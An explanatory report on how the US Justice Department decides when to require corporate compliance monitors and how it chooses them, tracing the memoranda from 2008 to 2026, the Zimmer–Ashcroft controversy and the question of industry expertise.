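# How the US Justice Department chooses corporate monitors, and what technical expertise it asks of them

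## What is a corporate monitor, and why did the Justice Department write rules for choosing one?

A corporate monitor is an independent outsider who checks whether a company is keeping the terms of a criminal settlement with the US Justice Department. The company hires and pays the monitor. The monitor reads company records, interviews staff, examines the controls meant to stop the crime from happening again, recommends changes and reports to the prosecutors. A monitorship is the monitor's work at one company and the period it covers. Monitors often bring a team, and since 2023 the Department has used "monitor" to mean the whole team as well as its leader.

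Before 2008 the Department had no written rules for choosing monitors. It now has several sets of rules, mainly from memoranda issued in 2008, 2018, 2022 and 2025. Much of the argument about them concerns former prosecutors. *Corporate Crime* (Larence, 2009), testimony to Congress from its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported that 23 of the 42 monitors companies had hired by autumn 2009 had once worked for the Department. Former prosecutors know how to investigate a company and how other prosecutors think, but some monitorships also require knowledge of how a company sells hip implants, for example, or how its software works.

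### Pleas, deferrals and non-prosecution

Prosecutors who have the evidence to charge a company can take it to trial, drop the matter or settle. In a plea agreement, the company pleads guilty and a court convicts it. In a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), prosecutors file charges in court, put the case on hold, and drop it if the company keeps its promises for an agreed time. In a non-prosecution agreement (NPA), prosecutors file no charges as long as the company keeps its promises, and the two sides keep the agreement themselves rather than filing it with a court. Lawyers and judges had used the terms DPA and NPA loosely for years before Craig Morford, then the acting Deputy Attorney General, the Department's second-ranking official, distinguished them in a footnote to *Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements* (Morford, 2008). This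 report follows his distinction.

The accounting firm KPMG signed a typical DPA in 2005, in a criminal tax case. It admitted wrongdoing in detail, shut down its private tax practice, promised to help investigators pursue its own people, and took on a monitor for three years. A judge approved the deal, and after 14 months the prosecutors asked the court to dismiss the case. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at the University of Virginia, described the case at a congressional hearing in March 2008, transcribed in the House Judiciary Committee's *Deferred Prosecution* (2009). At the same hearing, David Nahmias, the US Attorney (chief federal prosecutor) in Atlanta, said that if a company breaks its agreement, prosecutors may revive the case and can usually prove it with the company's own admissions.

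The standard example of why prosecutors might avoid convicting a company is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after it was indicted and convicted for destroying records about its client Enron. Thousands of people lost their jobs, most of whom had done nothing wrong. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction, but too late to save the firm. A DPA or NPA lets prosecutors collect money and force reforms without that kind of damage, and a monitor lets them check that the reforms are real.

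Prosecutors took to these agreements quickly. Larence counted 152 of them between 1993 and September 2009, 48 with a monitor. Garrett found 43 in the fourteen months after December 2006, more than in the almost four years before. Compliance Week reported in 2008 that almost half of the 2007 agreements included a monitor. Representative Hank Johnson, who had spent 27 years defending working people in Georgia, objected before a House Judiciary subcommittee that his clients had to face a judge to get a deferral. Linda Sánchez, who chaired the subcommittee, worried instead that a company facing indictment has so little bargaining power that it will accept almost any terms and almost any monitor.

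### Two contracts

A monitorship involves two contracts. The Department and the company sign a settlement, which describes what the monitor is to do. The company and the monitor then sign an engagement, which deals with fees. The Department relies on the monitor's work but has no contract with the monitor, so it has no contractual right to demand that work.

One small company told the GAO that its monitor went two years without sending the Department the half-yearly reports the settlement required, then ran up unexpectedly high costs catching up at the end. A senior lawyer in the Office of the Deputy Attorney General told the GAO that the Department could not compel a monitor to write such reports, even where the settlement required them. He thought the company was responsible for holding the monitor to account, for instance by including the monitor's duties and a right to terminate in the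 contract. Few companies had done so. Of the 13 that answered the GAO's survey, seven had no termination clause, three had a clause that barred them from terminating, and one could dismiss its monitor only if the Department agreed.

A company that haggles with its monitor is dealing with the person whose reports will help decide whether the charges come back. Larence described one company that thought its monitor's fees were unreasonably high and asked the US Attorney for help. The US Attorney told the company to settle the matter quickly with the monitor, and the company signed because it did not want to start the monitorship with a quarrel. Nine of the 13 companies in the survey, however, thought the total pay was reasonable for the work. The sample is small, and the GAO warned against generalising from it. The companies reported bills of $8,000 to $2.1 million a month.

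Taxpayers pay none of the monitor's fees, as defenders of monitors often point out. William Delahunt, a Massachusetts congressman and former district attorney, replied at the 2008 hearing that a monitor still performs a public function, and that the company's payments work rather like a fine. If he is right about the public function, the public has an interest in who gets the job, even though the company pays.

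### What force a memorandum has

The Department's rules on monitors are instructions from senior officials to prosecutors, not laws passed by Congress. Morford addressed his memorandum to the heads of the Department's components and all US Attorneys, and told them in his covering note that its principles "control" the selection and use of monitors in DPAs and NPAs. A prosecutor who ignores the principles is disobeying a superior. A company can complain if it thinks this has happened, but it cannot sue under the memorandum, because Morford wrote that it creates no rights "enforceable at law by any party".

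A memorandum's scope depends on who signed it. The Deputy Attorney General supervises the whole Department, including the 93 US Attorneys, so a memorandum from that office applies throughout the Department. The Criminal Division, which is based in Washington and handles many large corporate cases, also writes monitor memoranda, but these bind only its own lawyers. The division's head, Matthew Galeotti, issued the latest one in May 2025. *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* covers settlements between the division and a business, including plea agreements, which Morford had left out. It does not cover cases that a US Attorney's Office settles on its own. It also incorporates Morford's guidance, so the 2008 text is still in use.

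These memoranda do not govern other agencies. The Department of Health and Human Services, for example, can impose its own monitoring on a company, as it did with four companies in the case that led to the 2008 rules.

### The Zimmer case

Before 2008, each prosecutor's office decided for itself how to choose monitors. The GAO found that the Department usually took the lead, with officials suggesting people they knew or colleagues had recommended. In some agreements the company chose the monitor, and in a few the company and the Department chose together. Garrett looked at the agreements with monitors signed since 2003, of which there were at least 39. The post was advertised in one, and courts had any part in the choice in only three.

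In September 2007 Christopher Christie, the US Attorney for New Jersey, settled with five companies that together made nearly 95 percent of the hip and knee implants sold in the United States. His investigators had found that the companies used consulting contracts to reward surgeons for using their products. Some surgeons did little or no work for the money. Four companies signed deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs). The fifth, Stryker, had cooperated first and got a non-prosecution agreement (NPA) with the same reforms. All five accepted monitors for 18 months. *Five Companies in Hip and Knee Replacement Industry Avoid Prosecution* (2007), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey, introduced the monitors as follows.

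| Company | Settlement | Civil payment | Monitor | Earlier career, as announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmer | DPA | $169.5 million | John Ashcroft | US Attorney General |
| DePuy | DPA | $84.7 million | Debra Yang | US Attorney in Los Angeles |
| Smith & Nephew | DPA | $28.9 million | David Samson | Attorney General of New Jersey |
| Biomet | DPA | $26.9 million | David Kelley | US Attorney in Manhattan |
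| Stryker | NPA | None | John Carley | Corporate legal executive, counsel to the Federal Trade Commission |

All five were lawyers. The office mentioned no experience with medical devices for any of them.

The work involved more than law. The *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* between Zimmer and the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey required the company to assess each year how much help it needed from surgeons with product development, clinical studies and training. The assessment had to set out the hours, the number of consultants and the most Zimmer would pay at fair market value. The monitor had to approve the assessment and any contracts with new consultants. If he objected to a contract or a payment, it could not go ahead until Zimmer had dealt with the objection, subject to review by Christie's office. To do this well, someone on the monitor's team has to be able to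 tell a real need for an orthopaedic surgeon's advice from an invented one. The agreement allowed Ashcroft to hire such people at Zimmer's expense, but did not require him to know anything about the industry when he started.

The case became famous because of Ashcroft, who had been Christie's boss at the Justice Department. The agreement left the choice of monitor to Christie's office "after consultation with the Company". Zimmer disclosed in a securities filing that the fees would be an estimated $1.5 million to $2.9 million a month. Courthouse News Service broke that monthly sum down into a flat $750,000 for the senior leadership of Ashcroft's firm, legal and consulting work at up to $895 an hour, and up to $250,000 in expenses. Later accounts repeat the resulting estimate of $28 million to $52 million over 18 months. The early bills were near the low end of that range. Johnson said at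 the hearing that the firm had billed more than $7.5 million for the first five months, or about $1.5 million a month.

By January 2008 the contract had prompted the Department to review how monitors were chosen. Nobody had accused Christie or Ashcroft of wrongdoing, but aides to Attorney General Michael Mukasey worried about how it looked, according to the ABA Journal's *Ashcroft Contract Leads to Justice Department Policy Review*. In a 16 January letter to the head of the GAO, committee chairmen complained about no-bid monitoring contracts for former office-holders (U.S. Congress, 2008).

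Morford signed his memorandum on 7 March. The Department released it on 10 March, according to WilmerHale's *Department of Justice Issues Guidance Regarding the Selection and Use of Monitors* (2008), and the House hearing took place the next morning. The timing suggests that the Department wanted something to show Congress, though the Zimmer case may not have been the only reason for the guidance. Nahmias testified that officials had started to think about guidance around the fifth anniversary of the President's Corporate Fraud Task Force, once they had enough agreements to learn from. Morford's covering note lists internal discussions, existing agreements, case law and academic work as his sources, and does not mention Ashcroft. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As prosecutor, Christie struck unusual deals* (2014) and most other later accounts present Zimmer as the main reason. The case probably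 led officials to treat a slow project as urgent.

At the hearing Sánchez described the old system as "wild west". Ashcroft testified that he did not know whether Christie had considered anyone else and that he had not taken part in any bidding. He denied any conflict of interest, or even the appearance of one, which gave The Philadelphia Inquirer its headline, *Ashcroft No conflict over monitoring deal* (2008). Johnson pressed him on his invoices, which were one page long when other monitors' firms sent 78 or 200 pages. Ashcroft answered that the flat fee and the hourly rate covered different people on a team of about 30 that included lawyers, investigators, accountants and business consultants. As evidence of success he cited Zimmer's decision to extend its compliance program (its rules, training and checks for preventing crime) to every product line worldwide, which went beyond what the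 settlement required. That is some evidence of success. He also cited a $2.1 billion rise in Zimmer's market value, which is very weak evidence because share prices don't measure whether surgeons are still taking kickbacks.

Representative William Pascrell of New Jersey, a critic of Christie, also overstated his case when he said that Christie had picked former Justice Department associates in every instance. Going by the careers Christie's office announced, this was true of Ashcroft, Yang and Kelley, but not of Samson or Carley.

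Chris Cannon, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, made the best argument for the appointment. He thought that very few people could have done the job at Zimmer, and that anyone qualified would have relationships with the people doing the choosing. This is a real difficulty, and it gets worse as the subject gets more specialised. A prosecutor might therefore end up with someone he knows, but that doesn't justify considering only one candidate or deciding alone.

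The most useful exchange on expertise began when Sánchez cited press reports that Ashcroft had needed considerable time to learn Zimmer's business, and asked whether a monitor should be ready from the start. Timothy Dickinson, a lawyer who had served as the independent expert at Monsanto, said a monitor should know the relevant law on arrival but could fairly learn the industry on the job. George Terwilliger, a former Deputy Attorney General in private practice, agreed about the law. He added that lawyers absolutely have to learn the business first, or they will not know where to look for problems, and that this learning is "really expensive". Both men were describing their profession's usual practice, in which a monitor must already know the law and the company pays for the monitor to learn the industry. Neither considered choosing a monitor who already knows the industry and hires lawyers.

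### The Morford memorandum

Morford wrote one sentence acknowledging that lawyers, including former government lawyers, may have the right skills for a monitorship, but that "accountants, technical or scientific experts, and compliance experts" may have skills that suit a given settlement better. The Department has therefore accepted in writing since its first set of rules that a monitor need not be a lawyer. But Morford put this only in a comment, worded it as a possibility, and attached no procedure to it, so a prosecutor can choose a monitor without considering any engineers and break no rule.

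The memorandum first asks prosecutors to decide whether a monitor is needed at all, by weighing the potential benefits to the company and the public against the cost and the effect on the company's operations. Morford wrote that a monitor may make sense, for example, where a company has no effective compliance program or needs to set up internal controls, but may be unnecessary where the company has already left the line of business in which the crime took place. Later memoranda developed this rough comparison into longer tests.

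Nine principles follow: one on selection, six on the monitor's duties and two on duration.

The selection principle is the longest. Before anyone proposes a name, the prosecutors and the company should discuss what qualifications the case calls for. They must choose on merit, through a process designed to find a highly qualified person or firm, to avoid conflicts of interest and to give the public confidence in the result. Morford then added a series of safeguards, most of which read like a reply to Zimmer:

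- No US Attorney or head of a division may choose, accept or veto a monitor alone. Each office must form a committee that includes at least its ethics adviser, the chief of its criminal section and one more experienced prosecutor.
- Where practicable, the two sides should consider a pool of at least three qualified candidates. Either the company picks one from the pool and submits the name, or the prosecutors mark at least three as acceptable and the company chooses among those.
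- The Office of the Deputy Attorney General must approve every monitor.
- Prosecutors should turn down a candidate whose ties to the company or its people would make a reasonable person doubt the candidate's impartiality. They must also follow the general federal rules on their own conflicts of interest.
- The company should promise not to employ the monitor, or be affiliated with the monitor, for at least one year after the monitorship ends.

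The cooling-off period exists because a monitor who hopes for later work from the company may hesitate to report new misconduct to the government. It also covers indirect work through a subcontract.

Ashcroft told the subcommittee that he could very possibly have been chosen under these rules, and he was probably right. The memorandum does not bar someone merely for being a former prosecutor or a prosecutor's former boss. Christie would have needed to use a committee, normally compare Ashcroft with at least two other candidates, and get a signature from Washington. More people would have reviewed the choice, but the only reviewers the rules require are from the Department. Morford called for a committee "of prosecutors" and reserved no seat for anyone who knows the industry, even when the prosecutors have agreed that they need industry knowledge.

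By November 2009 the Department had signed six agreements that required a monitor under the new guidance and had filled four of the posts. Larence reported that in all four cases prosecutors had followed the memorandum and the company had either chosen the monitor, subject to approval, or supplied the names. The paperwork was incomplete for two of the four. In one of those, the Deputy Attorney General had given approval by telephone, and when the auditors asked about it, officials had to track down the people who had been on the call, one of whom had left the Department. Since August 2009 the Office of the Deputy Attorney General has had to fill in a checklist for each choice.

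The GAO also found that choosing a monitor, which normally took about two months from the signing of the agreement, took far longer in three cases after the Morford memorandum. One took 15 months, and in the other two nobody had been chosen after more than 17 months. The Department said the delays came from the difficulty of finding candidates with the right experience and resources who had no potential conflict with the company. A Department official denied that the new procedure itself had slowed things down. If so, the delays fit Cannon's point about the short list of candidates, because people who know a field well have often worked for the companies in it.

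The second principle is that a monitor is independent, not an employee or agent of either the company or the government, and not the company's lawyer. This was a change from Zimmer's agreement, signed six months earlier, which had the monitor working "exclusively for and at the direction of the Office". Under the third principle, the monitor's main job is to judge whether the company is complying with the settlement terms meant to prevent a repeat of the crime. This usually means testing the compliance program, which the company remains responsible for designing. The fourth principle keeps the job no broader than necessary, partly to hold down the cost. A monitor may need to understand what went wrong but has no mandate to investigate it again.

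Under the fifth principle, the monitor should be free to talk to both the company and the prosecutors, and written reports to both "may be appropriate". Representative Frank Pallone of New Jersey found that wording much too vague and wanted reports to be compulsory. The sixth principle lets a company refuse a monitor's recommendation, but the company or the monitor must then report the refusal and the company's reasons to the prosecutors. The prosecutors may hold the refusal against the company when they decide whether it has kept the agreement. A monitor therefore cannot give the company orders, and the influence of a recommendation depends largely on the prosecutors' opinion of the monitor.

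Under the seventh principle, the settlement should list the kinds of new misconduct that the monitor must report directly to the government and leave the rest to the monitor's discretion. Morford wrote that the monitor should bypass the company when the misconduct endangers public health, safety or the environment, involves senior managers or obstruction of justice, or carries some other substantial risk of harm, or when the government might want to investigate covertly. A monitor has to recognise a danger before reporting it, and in a technical business that takes technical knowledge. Morford did not make this connection, but it is one of the stronger reasons to take his sentence about scientific experts seriously.

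The eighth principle ties the length of the agreement to factors such as how serious the crime was, how far it had spread, whether senior managers took part, and how much of the repair work the company has already done. The ninth and last lets prosecutors extend a monitorship if the company has not met its obligations, or end it early if changed circumstances make it unnecessary, for example when a buyer with a good compliance program takes over the company.

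Congress remained skeptical of the guidelines, according to the title of the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *DOJ Establishes Guidelines for Corporate Monitors Congress Remains Skeptical* (2008). Garrett noted that the memorandum required neither public notice of a vacant post nor a judge's approval, and thought that both would ease suspicions of cronyism. Under Pallone's bill, H.R. 5086, a judge would choose the monitor from a pool of pre-qualified firms and the court would set the fees. Terwilliger objected that the Constitution leaves the executive branch to decide whether and how to settle a criminal case, so neither Congress nor the courts should dictate the terms. Pallone called this a red herring, since judges already approve the deferral in a DPA. He had the stronger argument on the narrow question of who picks the monitor. Garrett reminded the subcommittee that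 a court can already supervise a monitor when a company is convicted and put on probation. But a judge is no more likely than a prosecutor to know about hip implants, a problem the bill addressed, as far as Pallone described it, through the pre-qualified pool.

### The Grindler memorandum

In November 2009 the GAO recommended that every settlement explain what the Department could do about a dispute between a company and its monitor. Six months later Gary Grindler, Morford's successor as acting Deputy Attorney General, made this a tenth principle. In *Additional Guidance on the Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements*, Grindler (2010) told prosecutors that the Department is not a party to the contract between the company and its monitor, so it should not offer to arbitrate disputes over it. The Department's role should generally be limited to determining whether the company has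 complied with the settlement. That gives it a role in a dispute over a recommended change to the compliance program, but much less of one in a dispute with no bearing on compliance or law enforcement.

Grindler supplied two model clauses. The first lets a company that finds a recommendation too burdensome, impractical or expensive propose another way to achieve the same goal. If the company and the monitor still cannot agree, both present their views to the Department. Under the second, the company and the Department meet at least once a year to discuss the monitorship, including its scope and costs. These meetings give the company a regular chance to say that its monitor is charging too much or doesn't understand the business, although it must say so to the office that can revive the charges. Grindler did not change Morford's rules for selecting a monitor, as a later Department of Justice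 memorandum on civil settlements noted.

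## When does the Department require a monitor?

Every official who has rewritten the test for requiring a monitor since 2008 has kept Morford's comparison of benefits and costs. They have disagreed about what counts as a benefit or a cost, and about whether prosecutors should favor requiring a monitor when the answer isn't obvious.

### Benczkowski's test (2018)

The Criminal Division has had its own memorandum on monitors since June 2009. In October 2018 Brian Benczkowski, then head of the division, replaced it with one that filled in the benefit side of Morford's comparison. He told prosecutors to consider:

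- whether the crime involved false books and records, or took advantage of weak controls or a weak compliance program;
- whether it was widespread in the company, or senior managers approved it or helped with it;
- whether the company had since invested heavily in its compliance program and controls;
- whether anyone had tested the improvements to show that they would prevent or detect a similar crime.

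Prosecutors had to consider the burden a monitor would place on the company's operations as well as the financial cost, including whether they had defined the monitor's job too broadly.

A company that had behaved badly could therefore still avoid a monitor by repairing its compliance program before it settled. In its guidance on evaluating these programs (reproduced in handouts from ACC, an association of in-house lawyers), the Department distinguishes between two dates. Under the federal Sentencing Guidelines, a court calculating a fine considers whether the company had an effective program at the time of the crime. Benczkowski's question for prosecutors considering a monitor was about the program at the time of the settlement. Years can pass between the two, so a company under investigation has both the time and a good reason to improve its program.

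Benczkowski also told prosecutors to favour a monitor only where there was a demonstrated need and a clear benefit relative to the projected costs and burdens. A company whose program and controls were demonstrably effective and well resourced when it settled would probably not need one. In close cases, this worked much like a presumption against monitors, though he did not call it one.

### Monaco's test (2021 and 2022)

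In October 2021 Lisa Monaco, the Deputy Attorney General, withdrew any earlier guidance suggesting that monitors were disfavoured or the exception. The change applied to the US Attorneys' offices as well as the Criminal Division. In September 2022 she issued *Further Revisions to Corporate Criminal Enforcement Policies*, after a review that included the views of consumer advocates, academics, in-house lawyers, former monitors and others.

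Monaco wrote that prosecutors would apply no general presumption against a monitor and none in favour of one. Kenneth Polite, who then led the Criminal Division, passed her policy on to his own lawyers. Polite (2023), in *Revised Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, listed her ten factors, which in plain words are:

1. Did the company report the crime itself, in a way that meets the Department's rules on self-reporting?
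2. Does it now have an effective compliance program and good enough controls to catch a similar crime?
3. Has it tested them?
4. Was the crime long-lasting or widespread, or did senior people approve, assist or ignore it?
5. Did the wrongdoers exploit a weak compliance program or weak controls?
6. Did compliance staff take part, or fail to act on warning signs?
7. Did the company investigate properly, discipline the people responsible and end the business relationships that contributed to the crime?
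8. Has the business changed so much that a repeat is very unlikely?
9. Does the company face unusual risks because of its region, its industry or its customers?
10. Does a regulator already oversee it, or is another authority giving it a monitor?

Monaco's list is not exhaustive, and she gave the factors no weights. Only the factor about unusual risks directly concerns the nature of the industry, but a prosecutor may need to understand the industry to assess several of the others. For example, it is hard to judge whether a company's controls would detect another crime without knowing how its business works.

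Monaco made small but important changes to the wording of Benczkowski's general advice. As Polite restated it, the Department should favour a monitor where there is a demonstrated need and a clear benefit. This version omits the word "only" and the comparison with costs and burdens, although Morford's general instruction to consider costs still applied. Benczkowski had written that a company with an effective program would probably not need a monitor. Under Monaco, such a company "may not" need one, and its program must be tested and fully implemented as well as effective and well resourced. Where a program fell short, prosecutors should consider a monitor.

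Business groups did not believe that the new policy was neutral. The Institute for Legal Reform (2022), a business lobby, wrote that Monaco's 2021 memorandum clearly signalled a greater appetite for monitorships. Officials had answered worries about her policy on companies with earlier offences by saying that prosecutors had discretion, which the Institute considered too subjective to reassure anyone. The same complaint applies fairly well to the ten factors, since a prosecutor with a middling case could use them to justify either result. But it also applies to Benczkowski's list and to the list that replaced Monaco's.

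Monaco's one firm promise was that prosecutors would not impose a monitor on a cooperating company that reported its own crime and met certain conditions, according to the law firm Covington (2022). The main condition was that the company had to show, when it settled, that it had put an effective compliance program in place and tested it.

### Galeotti's test (2025)

Galeotti replaced Polite's memorandum in May 2025. He required Criminal Division prosecutors to consider four matters before imposing a monitor.

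Prosecutors must consider whether the crime was serious enough that a repeat would significantly affect US interests, and whether a monitor would reduce the risk of a repeat. Galeotti's examples include sanctions evasion, trade fraud and tariff evasion, procurement and healthcare fraud, and crimes that help drug cartels or terrorist organisations. Foreign bribery is included only where it "significantly impacts U.S. interests". Prosecutors also consider the company's history of offending as part of this assessment.

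**Other government oversight.** If the company's main regulator can ensure that the company builds an effective compliance program, "then there is no need for a monitor". Galeotti qualified this statement, the most categorical in the test, by adding that a proven history of crime under that regulator's supervision might be a reason to impose one.

Prosecutors look at the company's compliance program and culture at the time of the settlement, including what the company has already fixed, whether the managers from the time of the crime have left, and whether the program suits the company's current risks.

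Prosecutors ask whether a company's new controls have been in place long enough to show that they work, how the company measures them, and whether it can keep testing and updating them on its own.

Much of this appeared in the earlier lists, but the emphasis on US interests is new as a separate test. Prosecutors can use it to decide whether to require a monitor before anyone looks at the company's controls. Galeotti also told prosecutors to ask what a monitor would add to the promises that every settling company already makes to the division. One is that company leaders will personally certify at the end of the agreement, under penalty of law, that they have put an effective compliance program in place.

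Galeotti's 2025 considerations add to Monaco's ten factors rather than replace them. He told prosecutors to consider the factors in the Justice Manual, the Department's handbook for its lawyers, and Polite had cited the same section of the manual for the ten. Galeotti stated no presumption for or against monitors, but his memorandum gives prosecutors more reasons to refuse a monitor than to impose one.

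Galeotti wrote that the division will evaluate whether "third-party consultants, auditors, and other experts" hired before a settlement make a monitor unnecessary. Suppose a company with a software problem hires a good firm of software engineers to fix it and check the repair. The engineers may know far more about the problem than any monitor the company would later have proposed, and under the 2025 test they may be the reason it never gets one. But the company chooses them and defines their task, and they owe prosecutors no reports unless the settlement provides otherwise. The test therefore gives companies a reason to hire domain experts (people whose main qualification is knowledge of the industry or technology), but as their own contractors rather than as independent monitors.

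### The March 2026 enforcement policy

On 10 March 2026 the Department announced its first corporate enforcement policy to cover nearly all its criminal cases, including those handled by the US Attorneys' offices but not certain antitrust violations. Debevoise & Plimpton's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) describes three paths under the policy.

On the Part I path, prosecutors decline to charge the company. To qualify, it must report the crime voluntarily, cooperate fully, repair the damage and fix its causes. There must also be no aggravating circumstances, such as very serious harm or a recent criminal settlement, though prosecutors may still decline to charge if there are. The company gives up its illegal profits and compensates the victims.

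Part II covers companies that narrowly miss qualifying for Part I. For example, a company may have reported in good faith after the Department already knew about the crime, or aggravating circumstances may call for some criminal settlement. These companies get an NPA of less than three years, a fine at least 50 percent below the bottom of the guideline range, and no monitor. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* notes that prosecutors need not offer these terms if the aggravating circumstances are multiple or particularly egregious.

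All other companies fall under Part III, where prosecutors decide the form of the settlement, its length and the company's compliance obligations. This is now the main way a company can still get a monitor. The typical candidate is a company that did not report its misconduct before investigators arrived.

Monaco had also promised self-reporting companies that they would avoid a monitor, but she explicitly required them to have a tested compliance program. Under the 2026 policy, the program is one part of a broader duty to put things right. The company must find the root cause of the crime and implement an effective program suited to its risks, and prosecutors still have to judge whether it has done so. If they are satisfied and the company qualifies for Part II, they do not consider whether to impose a monitor.

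| Year | Starting point | What prosecutors consider | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (Benczkowski) | A monitor only where need and benefit are clear relative to cost | Four factors on the crime and the repairs, plus cost and burden | The section chief and senior leaders of the Criminal Division |
| 2021–2023 (Monaco, Polite) | No presumption either way | Ten unweighted factors | In the Criminal Division, the section chief and the division's head, who may delegate and usually does |
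| 2025 (Galeotti) | None stated, with closer scrutiny of cost | Four mandatory considerations, plus the factors in the Justice Manual | The section chief and the division's head, or whoever is acting in that post |
| 2026 (enforcement policy) | No monitor for companies that qualify for Part II | Self-reporting, cooperation, repair and aggravating circumstances | The head of the relevant division, the US Attorney or both, in coordination with the Office of the Deputy Attorney General |

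The approvals in the last row are for the settlement as a whole. Polite expected a deputy to approve most monitors, but under Galeotti's 2025 change, each one goes to the head of the division.

### One bribery case under three tests

A hypothetical case shows where these differences affect the result. An American maker of water pumps is about to settle. Over four years, its sales staff in one country paid $5 million in bribes to officials of a state water company. Two regional directors approved the payments, and the local compliance officer noticed strange invoices but did nothing. The losing bidders were all European. The company did not report the bribery. Prosecutors heard about it from a former employee, and the company then cooperated fully.

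The company has since fired the directors, spent $12 million on a new compliance program and hired an accounting firm to test its controls for three years. The controls have been running for seven months, and the firm has tested them in three of the fifteen countries where the company sells pumps. No regulator supervises the company's foreign sales.

*Under the 2018 test*, the weak controls and the directors' approval are reasons for a monitor, while the $12 million and the dismissals are reasons against one. The testing has started well but covers only a fifth of the countries. The company would probably avoid a monitor because Benczkowski's instruction is to favour one only where the need is clear, though a cautious prosecutor could disagree.

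Under the 2022 test, the prosecutor can no longer rely on that instruction. The company's failure to report itself now counts against it, as do the compliance officer's inaction and the lack of a regulator. Most of the controls are untested, and Monaco told prosecutors to consider a monitor in that situation, so the company probably gets one.

Under the 2025 test, the company probably avoids a monitor. The prosecutor has to explain how a repeat of the misconduct would significantly affect US interests, which is difficult when no American bidder lost a contract. The accounting firm may do enough of the work to make a monitor unnecessary, and the company's leaders will have to certify the program in any case. The outcome could easily be different if the losing bidders had been American and the company had a previous bribery conviction.

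Suppose instead that the company had reported the bribes before anyone else knew. In 2022 Monaco's promise would not have protected it from a monitor, because it had not finished testing its compliance program. Since March 2026 the company could expect either no charges or an NPA without a monitor, as long as prosecutors accepted the fixes it had made and did not consider the crime especially egregious. The state of its controls in the other twelve countries would matter much less.

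### How often prosecutors impose monitors

The GAO found that a little under a third of the agreements up to 2009 came with a monitor. Figures for later years are less complete. The Department continued to require monitors after Benczkowski's memorandum. Polite cites settlements that provided for them with Fresenius Medical Care in 2019, Balfour Beatty Communities in 2021 and Glencore in 2022, as well as one with Panasonic Avionics in 2018, a few months before the memorandum. Prosecutors also imposed them in very large cases, including those of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in 2023 and TD Bank in 2024.

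In 2025 the Fraud Section, then the Criminal Division's main unit for corporate crime, settled with 12 companies and imposed no monitor on any of them, according to *Takeaways From The DOJ Fraud Section's 2025 Year In Review* (Tonolli, 2026). Sean Tonolli had supervised many of these cases as a senior official of the section before he joined a law firm, so he was well placed to know but also had some stake in presenting the year as a success. His other figures suggest that the section was still pursuing companies. The settlements totaled $1.01 billion worldwide, and the section indicted three other companies, its first corporate indictments in 15 years.

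The lack of monitors in all 12 settlements, together with a memorandum that makes monitors harder to justify, probably reflects a change of policy. The figure would be weak evidence by itself. If prosecutors still imposed monitors at the older rate the GAO reported, 12 settlements in a row without one would happen by chance about one time in a hundred. If the true rate before 2025 was more like one in six, it would happen about one time in nine. The calculation is rough, because at least one of the 12 was a decision not to charge, which would not normally come with a monitor, and because the companies were not a random sample.

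In 2025 the Department also ended some existing monitorships early, which Morford's ninth principle allows. The most prominent was that of Glencore, a mining and commodities company that had accepted monitors in its 2022 settlements over bribery and market manipulation. Guidepost Solutions' *Recent Changes to Criminal Division Guidance Unlikely to Impact Antitrust Division Monitorships* describes a widespread belief that the Department was moving away from monitors and towards oversight by government or by the companies themselves. Guidepost is a consultancy that does monitoring work, so it has a commercial reason to follow the trend.

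It is not clear whether prosecutors have imposed any monitors in 2026. Foreign bribery cases used to be a major source of monitors, but the Department has resolved few this year. Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Agricultural Company Enters Into $10M FCPA Resolution* counts a DPA with the grain trader Scoular on 17 July as only the second corporate bribery resolution of 2026. The first was a decision not to charge, so until July prosecutors had no bribery settlement that year to attach a monitor to. In February, Tonolli thought it "remains to be seen" when the Fraud Section would require a monitor under the 2025 standards.

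### Are fewer monitors a good idea?

Galeotti's main complaints were about expense and intrusion. When he announced the 2025 memorandum, he said that monitors can "stray from their core mission, and unduly interfere with business", according to Anti-Corruption Report's *Assessing the Criminal Division's 2025 Take on Compliance Monitors*, and that they can create an adversarial relationship with the company. Monitors can be expensive, as the bills in the GAO's survey show. But that may be a reason to control their fees rather than to do without a monitor, and Galeotti's memorandum does control them, by capping hourly rates and requiring prosecutors to approve a budget. Those controls weaken his case for treating cost as a reason not to have a monitor.

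Companies complain that monitors are intrusive partly because monitors may not understand the business. Galeotti wrote that a monitor is an outsider who "may not always be fully attuned to the company's business operations", and that prosecutors should therefore not assume bad faith when a company resists a recommendation. That seems fair. It is also a reason to choose monitors who know the business, since they would make fewer pointless recommendations and be harder to put off with a technical excuse.

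Oversight by an existing regulator is a better reason not to require a monitor. A bank with examiners permanently on site may gain little from a second set of outsiders, and a regulator can stay after a three-year settlement ends. The strength of this reason depends on whether the regulator looks at the conduct in question and has the staff to do so. An agency that checks whether a medical device is safe does not necessarily check how the company pays surgeons. Galeotti recognised part of this problem when he told prosecutors to consider crimes committed under a regulator's supervision. He did not tell them to ask whether the regulator has the necessary technical knowledge, although "sufficient oversight" could be read to include it.

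Promising no monitor to companies that report their own crimes also creates a useful incentive. A monitor is one of the outcomes companies dread most, because they control how they improve their own compliance programs but not what a monitor will do. The promise may therefore persuade them to report crimes that prosecutors would never have discovered. But a company can be honest about its past crimes and still have controls that wouldn't prevent the next one. Monaco's condition that a company test its program addressed this problem directly, though this made the reward less certain.

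The weakest substitutes for a monitor are those that depend on the company. An executive who signs a certification at the end of a settlement has a serious incentive to be truthful, because lying risks prosecution, but knows only what the staff have passed on. The certification also comes too late to correct a program that has been failing for two years. A consultant can find problems sooner, but the company can end the contract, and a consultant who wants more work has reason to be lenient. Morford's cooling-off period reflects the same concern. These substitutes make most sense where the crime was limited and prosecutors can check the results themselves, which requires being able to tell a good technical report from a bad one.

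How often a monitor is worth having remains unclear, because it depends on whether monitored companies go on to commit fewer crimes. The evidence on that is limited, and is discussed further below with former prosecutors.

### Which memoranda are in force in December 2026?

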